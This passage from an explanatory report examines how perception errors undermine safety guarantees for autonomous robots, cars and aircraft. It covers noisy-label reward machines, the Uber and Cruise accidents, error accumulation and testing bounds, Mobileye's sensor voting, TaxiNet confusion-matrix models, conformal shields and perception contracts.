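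(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

Collisions are much rarer than this for a careful robot, so most reports from an equally accurate collision detector would be false alarms.

In the 2024 experiments, the sensors' positive reports were right 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. When only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy, agents with learned machines often matched agents with handwritten ones. The exceptions were the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of the four-location task. When every sensor was noisy, the runs at 50% did not finish within 24 hours, and Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at about 75%.

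The extended paper replaced the agents' lookup tables with neural networks and added WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. It tested the agents with reports that were right 100%, 90% and 80% of the time. Prob-IRM performed nearly as well as the handwritten machine in almost every case, though it did worse on the four-location task at 80%. An older method, which learns a machine but treats the labels as correct, solved all the office tasks without noise and did much worse with noise. A network with memory and no machine failed every office task. It solved two of the three WaterWorld tasks, at least one of them much more slowly.

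When reports were right 80% of the time, agents handled sequences of three locations, began to struggle at four and did very badly at five, because longer runs are less likely to be free of label errors.

The handwritten machine described the coffee task perfectly, but it did worse than the learned one when every sensor was noisy. At each step, a little probability leaked into its "task complete" state, and the run stopped once half the probability was in final states. This probability built up more slowly in the learned machine. A specification that is right for perfect labels is therefore not always the best one to use with noisy labels.

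The simulated sensors are also easier to work with than real classifiers. When Parac and colleagues replaced them with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, neither the learned nor the handwritten machine performed well. The errors now varied from predicate to predicate, which is closer to what a robot with a camera would face, although the world was still a small grid.

### Two road accidents

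On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "other" and vehicle, and then between bicycle and "other", ending on bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each change of class discarded her tracking history, so the path predictor had to start again. It treated an "other" object with no history as stationary, and at times it predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would continue along the next lane.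 Given these inputs, the predictor behaved as its designers intended. Unlike the approval example, where a wrong memory survives correct labels, the changing labels here made the software discard a correct memory of someone moving steadily across the road for several seconds.

The software detected the collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. This delay was also deliberate, because Uber worried that false alarms would trigger needless emergency manoeuvres. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down. It hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

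The labels were only one factor in the crash. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and the company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

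In the second accident, on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

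Exponent found that the software had classified the impact as a side collision. The car was designed to stay stopped after a frontal collision but to pull over out of traffic after a side collision, so it pulled over. A monitor that checked the rule "after a frontal collision, stay stopped" against the software's own labels would have found no violation. One of the cameras had the woman's legs in view and the software briefly detected them, but it did not classify or track them, so no later label reversed the decision. A rule that kept the car still after any impact would have been safe under either label, though it would also have blocked lanes after minor scrapes.

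Exponent also noted that an attentive human driver would have realized that something serious had happened and checked before driving on. Quinn Emanuel criticized Cruise's conduct after the accident. Employees had shown regulators a video of it without clearly telling them that the car had dragged the woman. The firm found no intent to deceive, though this finding deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

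## How label errors accumulate over a long run

A labeler that misses one hazard in a thousand can still lead to violations over a long run, because "always not collision" has to hold at every step. Suppose a delivery robot makes 10,000 decisions a day, 1% of them are hazardous because somebody is in its path, and the labeler misses 0.1% of those hazards. Suppose also, pessimistically, that every miss ends in a violation. The robot then meets 100 hazards a day and commits one violation every ten days, on average.

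Its owners care about the chance of at least one violation. Let h be the share of steps that are hazardous, m the share of hazards that the labeler misses, and T the number of steps. Any particular step is a missed hazard with probability hm, here one in 100,000. The *union bound* is a rule of probability: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The sum counts a day with two misses twice, so it can only overshoot. For the robot,

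P(at least one miss) ≤ T · h · m = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The union bound holds however the misses are related to one another. If they are independent, so that a miss at one step makes a miss at another neither more nor less likely, there is an exact answer. As with the probabilistic shield, the chances of getting safely through each step multiply, so

P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − hm)ᵀ = 1 − (0.99999)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

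Now suppose engineers have proved that a robot with correct labels has at most a one-in-a-million risk of a violation at each step, or about 1% over 10,000 steps. On a day without label errors, the robot does exactly what it would have done with perfect labels, so such days contribute at most 1% to the total risk. Days with a miss contribute 9.5%, so the total is at most about 10.5%. Even if the engineers improved their proof until the proven risk was zero, the 9.5% would remain. To reduce the labeler's contribution to 1% as well, they would need a miss rate of one in 10,000.

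| Period | Chance of a violation from missed hazards | Chance from the proven per-step risk |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 30 days | 95% | 26% |
| One year | practically 100% | 97% |

A risk of one in a million per step is large over a year too, because the robot takes 3.65 million steps.

Not every missed hazard hurts someone. If people step out of the robot's way 98% of the time, the daily chance of a violation from missed hazards falls to about 0.2%, and the yearly chance to about 52%. Engineers can learn how often people step aside only by watching them around the robot.

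### Errors that come in clusters

Errors are rarely independent, and the effect of this depends on what it takes to cause harm. Suppose the robot's lens gets smeared on one day in a thousand, and the labeler misses everybody on that day and nobody on the others. The average miss rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one violation on any given day is 0.1%, compared with 9.5% if errors were independent. The expected number of violations is the same in both cases, because the bad day has a hundred of them.

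Correlated errors weaken safeguards that rely on repetition. Suppose the labeler misses a person with probability 0.001 in each frame, and the robot hits the person only if the labeler misses them in three frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of a collision per hazard is 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the robot could run for thousands of years without a collision. If the misses are fully correlated, the labeler misses the same person in all three frames or in none, so the chance is one in a thousand, the same as with a single frame.

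Even partial correlation between errors can invalidate the calculation. Suppose one person in 500 wears dark clothes against a dark wall, and the labeler misses such people in half of all frames but never misses anyone else. The average miss rate is again 0.1%, but the chance of three misses in a row is 0.002 × 0.5³, or one in 4,000, which is 250,000 times the figure for independent errors. At a hundred hazards a day, the chance of at least one such run of misses is about 2.5% per day. At ten frames per second, consecutive images of the same person in the same light are nearly identical, so cubing the miss rate is almost certainly wrong. It is better to count how many *people* the labeler misses in three consecutive frames.

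### How much testing a rate needs

Suppose that testers show the labeler n independent hazards and it detects all of them. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The testers can rule out that rate at 95% confidence once this chance drops below 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − m) is about −m for small m, they need

n ≈ 3 / m.

Supporting a claim that the miss rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 test hazards with no misses, and supporting a claim of at most one in a million takes about 3 million. If the system misses one hazard during the test, the 0.1% claim takes about 4,700 hazards.

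These are counts of hazards, not steps. The robot meets 100 hazards a day, so it would need a month of driving to collect 3,000 and about 82 years to collect 3 million. The hazards also have to be independent. If each encounter with a pedestrian lasts ten steps, 3,000 hazardous frames show only 300 people, and a test with no misses on 300 people supports a bound of 1% on the miss rate per person. Testers can stage hazards to save time, but then the result depends on how closely the staged hazards resemble the ones on the pavement.

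Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the figure that human driving in the United States causes about one fatal accident per million hours. They think society will demand that self-driving cars be a thousand times safer, with one per billion hours. They prove that a system that fails with probability p per hour has at least a 13.5% chance of completing a test of 1/p hours without failing (the true figure is close to 37%). A billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles, without a fatal accident would therefore not be enough to show that a car meets the target. They add that the test would have to start again after every change to the driving software.

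### Three sensing systems instead of a billion hours

The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, had two answers to this problem. For the driving decisions they proposed a proof. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, turns a driver's duty of care into formulas, beginning with the distance a car must keep from the car ahead. It assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as possible, while the car behind accelerates for a short response time and only then brakes, fairly gently. The car behind must still stop in time:

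d = v·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B,

where v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is the least braking that the rule demands of it, and B is the front car's maximum braking. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of half a second, and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B, the distance is about 40 metres. When the gap is smaller than d, the situation counts as "dangerous" and the rear car must brake.

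Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows the full set of rules, which covers following distance, lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to reproduce the part of the proof about following distance.

"Dangerous" is a predicate that the car has to evaluate from sensor data. If the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, there is no gap to compare with the safe distance d. The target of one error per billion hours therefore applies to perception as well, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not prove that perception meets it. They estimate that testing perception directly would require recording data from 3.3 million cars for a year. Instead, they propose building three sensing subsystems on different technologies and having the car treat a situation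 as safe if at least two of them classify it as safe.

For the vote to miss a danger, at least two subsystems must miss it, and there are three pairs that could. Suppose that each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and that any two miss one together with probability at most c·p². The constant c is 1 if their errors are independent and larger if they tend to fail together. By the union bound, the vote misses a danger with probability at most 3cp². False alarms matter too, since needless hard braking at speed can cause a crash from behind, and the same reasoning gives 3cp² for them. The total is at most

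6 · c · p².

With c = 1, a total of one in a billion requires each subsystem's error rate p to be about one in 77,000. Testers can check each subsystem separately against that rate with something like 100,000 hours of recorded driving, whereas testing the total directly would take billions of hours.

The saving depends entirely on c. The argument for a small c is based on the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Cameras and lidar (laser scanning) both suffer in fog and heavy rain, but the authors expect cameras to miss objects and lidar to detect objects that do not exist. They also expect a car in such conditions to be driving slowly, which makes a needless emergency stop less dangerous.

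This makes it plausible that different sensors have fewer errors in common than identical ones. It doesn't establish the value of c, and the planned test can't either. With c = 1, two given subsystems should miss a danger together about once in 6 billion hours. Suppose they actually do so once in 10 million hours, perhaps when a lorry has shed a load that neither detects. Then c is about 600 and the vote fails at least a hundred times as often as the target allows, but a test of 100,000 hours has a 99% chance of containing no joint miss. A test of that length with no joint misses would only rule out, at 95% confidence, joint rates above 3 per 100,000 hours, which is 30,000 times the target. Confirming the joint rate directly would take more than the billion hours of driving that the plan was meant to avoid.

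Subsystems can also share causes of error besides the weather. They may learn from examples labeled by the same people, or send their output to the same downstream software, which is where the Uber car's errors arose. Voting can also discard a correct detection. If only the lidar detects a pedestrian, the other two subsystems outvote it.

### Putting measured error rates into the model

Engineers who cannot make label errors negligible can calculate how the errors affect the whole system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres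 from the line or has turned more than 35 degrees away from it.

A direct proof would have to cover the camera, the weather and a network with 24 layers. The researchers replaced all three with a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts, for each true label, how often each label was predicted. They divided the distance from the line into five bands and the angle into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which the true position was known. For the angle, the counts were:

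| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Each row gives the probabilities of the three readings for one true heading. The researchers combined this table, and a similar one for distance, with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, which is like the Markov decision process behind a probabilistic shield except that the controller has already fixed the actions. A *probabilistic model checker*, here a program called PRISM, can then calculate the probability that the aircraft reaches a failure state within a given number of steps.

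In this model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead never fails if the readings are correct. With TaxiNet's readings, the published rates give a 27% chance that the controller turns the aircraft right at the first step, usually because the network has labelled a straight heading as left. The aircraft is then one band to the right of the centre and pointing right. The controller has a 20% chance of holding this heading, which takes the aircraft to the outermost band, and then a 17% chance of holding it again, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The chance of leaving the taxiway by this route in three steps is the product of these, 0.9%. PRISM accounts for every route, and took less than a tenth of a second to do so for 30 steps. The calculation takes no longer for a larger network, because it uses only the table of rates.

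Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard. From a separate set of 5,554 images, they extracted patterns of activity inside the network that were associated with large errors. When one of these patterns appears, the system discards the image and takes another, and it gives up after a set number of rejections in a row (ten in the published code). The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. Accuracy on the rest rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for distance, and the calculated failure probabilities fell. The calculated chance of giving up was very small, but the model assumes that each new image has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, which makes ten rejections in a row a 3-in-100-million event. An aircraft standing on a badly lit taxiway would take ten nearly identical images, so if the guard rejected the first, it would probably reject the others too.

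The measured rates are estimates, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability. This calculation was much harder, and they could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. To get that far, they left out every error that had not occurred in the data, such as reading a left heading as right. Leaving these errors out made little difference in the one case where they could compare the results. But zero errors in 2,101 images are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about 1 in 700, and an error that common would occur in a longer run.

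### Bright and dark taxiways

The method assumes that the test images are independent draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions stay the same. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the Boeing images by lighting and found that TaxiNet got the heading right in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. They then built a separate model for each kind of light and calculated the chance of failure over two stretches of 20 steps:

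| Lighting in the two stretches | Start near the centre, pointing straight | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The pooled row uses a single confusion matrix for all the images, as in the earlier study. Its 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. In effect, the pooled model picks the lighting at random at every step, but real darkness persists from one step to the next.

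Since nobody can know the lighting in advance, Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for any sequence of stretches. It requires a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be at the start of a stretch. The condition must limit the chance of failure during that stretch to ε, whatever the light, and it must hold again at the end if the aircraft has not failed. The chance of failure over k stretches is then at most

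1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

This is the formula for independent errors, but here the light in one stretch may depend on the light in the stretch before. For bright light alone, a suitable condition holds with ε = 0.01, which bounds the risk at 9.6% over ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark, the condition holds with ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after five stretches. The bound is valid but not tight, so the true risk can be well below it.

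Another test isolates the effect of perception. A simulated model racing car uses a small neural network to estimate its position from lidar, and its controller completes every track safely if it receives the true position. With the network's estimates, the calculated chance of failure in normal starting conditions was 6.9% on a track with four right turns and 33.8% on one with four left turns, although a proof that assumed correct labels would have shown both tracks to be safe.

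The researchers warn readers to take the high failure rates "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse. The comparisons are more informative than the absolute numbers. They show that this network needs improvement on left turns and that TaxiNet should probably not be used to steer aircraft in the dark. Someone also has to decide which conditions get their own matrix, since dusk, for example, is neither "bright" nor "dark".

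### Checking the rates in a new place

Operators will eventually use the system somewhere that the test images do not cover. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a step for this case. Like Scarbro and Mangal's work, it replaces single error rates with intervals that contain all the true rates with confidence 1 − α. A model checker then finds the worst case within the intervals, so with confidence 1 − α, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

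In the new place, the operator collects examples with known true states and uses them to estimate the new error rates and the uncertainty in those estimates. The method then calculates the probability, 1 − γ, that the new rates lie inside the old intervals. If they do, the old safety bound still applies without repeating the verification. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new rates, but they weaken the bound because it has to cover worse cases.

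Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic task and on a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley, with a network estimating its position from images. They report that the check reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. A low score doesn't mean that the new conditions are more dangerous, because a labeler that had become much more accurate would also fall outside the old intervals.

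The method calculates the probability separately for each small region of the state space, then combines the results into one score. Taking the lowest value would be the cautious choice, and the theorem about new environments is for the most conservative version of the method. In practice the researchers recommend the median, because regions with few examples get very low values even when nothing is wrong. But hazards are rare, so these regions are likely to include the dangerous ones. With the median, the score could be high even if nearly half the regions had error rates far outside their intervals.

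### What a confusion matrix leaves out

A confusion matrix does not record the order in which errors occur. The Markov chain for the taxiing aircraft draws each reading independently, given the aircraft's current position, and this gives the three-step route off the taxiway a probability of 0.9%. If low sun causes the errors and lasts for all three readings, the probability could be as high as 17% with the same matrices, which is the smallest of the three chances in that calculation. Separate matrices for bright and dark images account for some of this dependence, but the chain still draws readings independently within each kind of light.

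The matrix also averages over all cases that share a label. Suppose one person in a thousand on the robot's route uses a wheelchair, and the labeler misses every wheelchair user but never misses anyone else. The matrix then has the same 0.1% miss rate as before, even though the rate is 100% for a wheelchair user who lives on the route. Distance bands similarly group unlike cases. In the taxiing study, an aircraft 1.7 metres from the line shares a row with one 4.7 metres away, although the images from the two positions look quite different.

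Each count also depends on how the images were collected. The taxiing data contain 4,084 images from the central band but only 629 from the far-right band, where one more mistake takes the aircraft off the taxiway. A different controller would put the aircraft in different places, which could change the error rates.

Finally, a matrix contains the average error rate for a true state, but the controller has to act on one particular image. In these models, the controller receives a single reading from TaxiNet whether the image was easy to classify or two headings fitted it almost equally well. In the second case, conformal prediction would pass on both headings, because it outputs a set of labels.

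## Planning for a set of possible states instead of one label

When an image fits two headings almost equally well, a controller that receives both can look for an action that is safe for either. The perception step returns every state it cannot rule out, and the system takes only actions that are safe in all of them. The shield of Carr and colleagues worked this way for the child behind the van, but it had to keep every state that could have produced the observed label, even through an error that occurs once in a million frames. Conformal prediction drops unlikely states, but it sometimes drops the true one, and the engineers choose how often they can tolerate that.

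### Conformal prediction step by step

The method works with any trained network and doesn't look inside it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the standard recipe:

1. Choose an error rate α and a *nonconformity score* s(x, y), a number that grows as label y fits input x less well. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to y.
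2. Collect n *calibration* examples that the network did not see in training, and compute the score of the true label for each.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q̂.
4. For a new input, output the *prediction set*, which contains every label with a score of at most q̂.

Suppose there are nine calibration images of a taxiway, α is 0.2, and the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q̂ is 0.60, and a heading enters the set if the network gives it a probability of at least 0.40. Three new images might then give these results:

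| Straight | Left | Right | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | {straight} |
| 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 | {straight, left} |
| 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 | empty |

The network was unsure about the third image, but because the set for that image is empty, every action is trivially safe in all of its states. A careful implementation therefore treats an empty set as if it contained every state.

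The method guarantees that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the nine calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, so it is among the eight smallest with probability 8/10. In that case it is no larger than q̂, and the true label is in the set. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but a poor network produces larger sets.

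The claim that nothing distinguishes the new example from the calibration examples assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of these examples is equally probable. This assumption holds for independent draws from one fixed source, but it fails when the calibration images are from July and the new image is from the first morning of snow.

Even when the assumption holds, the 1 − α guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 1% of the delivery robot's frames are hazardous and α is 0.01, the labeler could leave the true state out of its set for every hazardous frame and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can bound the miss rate among hazards by calibrating on hazardous frames alone. For a bound of 0.1%, they need at least 999 such frames, because the formula in step 3 gives no valid position with fewer.

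### A shield that respects every state in the set

Scarbro and colleagues combine these sets with their shield for perfect perception, which lists the allowed actions in each state. When the network returns a set of states, the conformal shield allows an action only if it is on the list for every state in the set. To build it, engineers need a model of the aircraft's motion and labeled images, but not a model of how a taxiway looks to a camera.

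Their test uses a small simulated robot and the same 15 combinations of distance and heading as the earlier taxiing study. At each step, the robot moves forward and goes straight, left or right. The chosen action happens with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05, to represent wind and faulty actuators. The researchers collected 5,500 images and used 60% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. They tried coverage levels (1 − α) of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and ran the shield with risk thresholds λ of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a lookahead of five steps.

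They then counted how often each true state led to each prediction set, and used PRISM to calculate the outcomes of runs of up to 30 steps. They calculated these for an agent that always takes the worst allowed action, one that picks an allowed action at random, and one that takes the safest one. For comparison, they ran the same network without prediction sets, under a shield that treated the network's single best guess as correct.

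The conformal shield generally led to fewer failures than this baseline, but it sometimes left the agent stuck, with no allowed action. The baseline agent never got stuck because its shield allowed at least one action in every state. At 95% coverage, the agent with the conformal shield seldom got stuck and completed more runs than the baseline. At the higher coverage levels, the prediction sets grew, and the agent was very likely to get stuck and completed fewer runs. Part of the drop in failures at those levels therefore occurred because the agent got stuck before it could leave the taxiway.

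The paper's model of the motion shows how an agent gets stuck. Suppose the aircraft is in the far-left band, and the network cannot tell whether it points left or right. If it points left, it has to turn right, because going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning further left rotates it too far. If it points right, turning further right rotates it too far. Each state has a safe action, but no action is safe in both.

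The simulated aircraft also has no brakes, which makes this worse. The study by Scarbro and colleagues leaves out halting, taking another reading and calling a human operator. For the delivery robot, "stop" would be on almost every list, so its caution would cause delays. A car on a motorway can't always stop safely. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes a robot with a separate fallback controller, which takes over if the predicted chance of spilling a bottle gets too high at any point in the planned movement. The fallback only helps if it is safe in every state that remains possible.

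### The guarantee that is still missing

The abstract of Scarbro and colleagues' paper describes the construction as "resulting in local safety". The theory section more cautiously describes a desired guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the action the shield allows has a risk of at most λ. Even this guarantee assumes that perception is perfect from the next step onwards and that the agent then acts as safely as it can.

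The calibration images came from an agent without a shield that chose its actions uniformly at random. Such an agent visits different parts of the taxiway than the shielded agent does, so the two see different distributions of images. The guarantee would follow easily if the distributions were the same. Scarbro and colleagues propose a loop in which engineers calibrate the network, run the shielded agent, collect new images from its runs and calibrate again. They leave to future work whether this loop would establish the local guarantee. They also leave open a bound on the risk of a whole run, which they had proved only for agents with perfect perception.

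The evidence that conformal shields reduce failures is thus a calculation for one simulated taxiway. A bound for a whole run would also have to account for the chance of error adding up over the steps. With 99.5% coverage at each of 30 steps, the union bound would limit the chance that the set ever misses the true state to 15%. With 95% coverage, the bound would be 150%, which is uninformative. Scarbro and Mangal, two of the same researchers, later replaced conformal sets with intervals around the error rate in each state, partly because a change in the agent's policy can break exchangeability.

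### Perception contracts

Researchers at the University of Illinois have approached the problem from the other end. Conformal prediction starts from an image and asks which states are possible. A *perception contract* starts from a state and fixes which readings the perception module may produce there. Formally, it is a map M from states to sets of readings, with two properties:

- *Conformance*: in every state x of a given region, and in every environment e of a given set (say, a range of lighting), the module's actual reading h(x, e) lies in M(x).
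- *Correctness*: the system meets its safety requirement even if, at each step, it may receive any reading in M(x).

Suppose the delivery robot must start braking while a standing person is at least 2 metres away, and it brakes when its camera reports a distance under 3 metres. A contract could require that the reported distance never exceed the true one by more than 0.8 metres. The robot then brakes no later than the first frame taken with the person less than 2.2 metres away. At 1.5 metres per second and ten frames per second, it moves 15 centimetres between frames, so it starts braking at least 2.05 metres from the person. An engineer can prove this without modelling how the camera estimates distance, and a tester can check the 0.8-metre bound separately from the brakes.

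If both properties hold, the real system is safe by induction. The system starts in a state that the correctness proof covers, and at each step the actual reading is one of those in M(x), so the next state is also covered. The region in the conformance property has to contain every state that the system can reach, but a very crude overestimate is enough, so the region can be chosen before the analysis is finished. The contract can then be used to prove a much tighter bound on the reachable states.

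The difficulty is choosing the size of M. A contract that permits every reading in every state holds for any module, so it cannot be used to prove anything.

Lane keeping was the first application. The system in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) uses a neural network called LaneNet to find lane markings in camera images, fits curves to them, and computes the car's distance from the lane's centre and its angle to the lane. The car must stay inside its lane on a straight road. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reports that researchers built the lane-keeping contract from data and verified its correctness by program analysis, but checked conformance only on recorded inputs and outputs. Scarbro and colleagues criticize this early work for offering no formal bound on how often the readings stay inside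 the contract.

### Building and refining a contract from data

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, supply such a bound. Their algorithm samples states and environments, runs the real perception code on them, and fits a ball of permitted readings for each state. One regression gives the centre of the ball. A second, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average, gives a radius large enough to hold the desired share of readings. If a share p̂ of n samples falls inside the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

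p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The researchers needed about 34,500 samples to be 99.9% confident that the true share is within one percentage point of the measured one, and they took 40,000. Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract fixed before sampling, and they fitted theirs to the same samples. This probably matters little with so many samples and such a simple contract.

A contract that fits the data may still be too loose to prove safety. The algorithm therefore computes every state the system could reach under the readings the contract permits. If all of these states break the requirement at some moment, it reports a counterexample. If only some do, it splits the starting states into smaller groups, drops the environments where the module's readings are worst, and fits a new contract to what is left. Li and colleagues prove that this process ends with either a contract or a counterexample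 if the contract converges to the module's actual readings as the set of environments shrinks, and the system is never exactly at the boundary of its requirement.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated aircraft. The first uses a camera to land, approaching from 2.3 kilometres out at a height of 120 metres. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of progressively smaller boxes or abandon the landing. The ambient light and the angle of the sun vary between environments. The second is a racing drone that flies through gates in a photorealistic copy of the researchers' laboratory, with varying light and fog.

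| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the state | 6 | 12 |
| Target share of readings inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Share measured when fitting the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share measured in separate simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the approved environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Safe flights in the excluded environments | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

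The approved set for landing has a shape that a designer might not have guessed. With the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, the module failed in nearly normal ambient light because glare washed out the runway. It worked in dimmer ambient light because the sun made up for the missing brightness. For a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated flights from it violated the requirement.

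These results are good evidence that the method finds dangerous conditions, but weaker evidence that the approved conditions are safe. The proof requires *every* reading to lie inside the contract, and in the 30 landing flights, 1.4% of roughly 30,000 readings fell outside it, or about 14 per flight. One flight also left the region where the proof guaranteed it would stay, although it still landed safely. The proof therefore covers an idealized module. For the real module, the evidence of safety is the 30 safe flights, which are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

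The drone fits the definition even less well. Its software estimates position from earlier images as well as the current one, so its reading depends on more than the current state and environment. The researchers handled this by collecting samples along the planned route, and would need to collect new ones for a different route.

### Correcting readings while the system runs

A contract says which readings belong to a known state, but a running system knows the reading and not the state. Miao and colleagues turn the contract around. For a reading y, they take all the states that could have produced it,

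M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)},

and the controller acts as if the system were in the riskiest of them. They prove that this keeps the system safe if the module conforms to the contract and if one can rank the states by risk, so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

This ranking suits braking, because a driver who brakes for the nearest possible car has also braked for a more distant one. It suits steering badly, because a car that may be near either the left or the right edge of its lane needs opposite corrections in the two cases, as with the two possible headings on the taxiway. Planning for one state therefore doesn't cover the other. Miao and colleagues set the weights in their risk measure by trial and error to meet the condition.

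They tested the method on simulated cars that follow another vehicle along a lane, using two common networks to find the lane and the vehicle ahead. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the 9 in clear weather were safe with the networks. The researchers then learned the reversed contract from 5,000 pairs of readings and true states, and used it to correct the readings. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and kept the other 9 safe. In the safe runs, the cars took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

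Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was not in the set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another, and 6 of 15 with the third, although the roads, weather and networks were the same. This is probably because the controllers took the car into different positions, and the learned sets were worse in some positions than in others.

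Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested a similar idea on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad. A small network turns each camera estimate of the pad's position into an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. If the ellipsoid is small enough to fit in the 10-centimetre-wide target box, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies closer and measures again. It landed safely in all 10 runs, while a version that relied on its first estimate missed the box in 9 of 10.

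When a machine is uncertain, measuring again is better than getting stuck, but it works only if the machine can wait and the next measurement is better than the last. Sun and colleagues do not guarantee that it will be. Their sets were also sensitive to the delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter, which was the main source of error. In a test of a few hundred measurements, the ellipsoid missed the true position 0.19% of the time with the delay used in training. As they increased the delay in four steps, the miss rate rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%.

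### What each method proves and what it costs

| | Conformal shield | Perception contract |
|---|---|---|
| Set | The states that fit an image | The readings that a state may produce |
| Proven statement | The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α; there is no bound yet on the shielded agent's risk | Every run is safe if every reading stays inside the contract |
| Where it holds | Inputs exchangeable with the calibration data | The listed starting states and environments |
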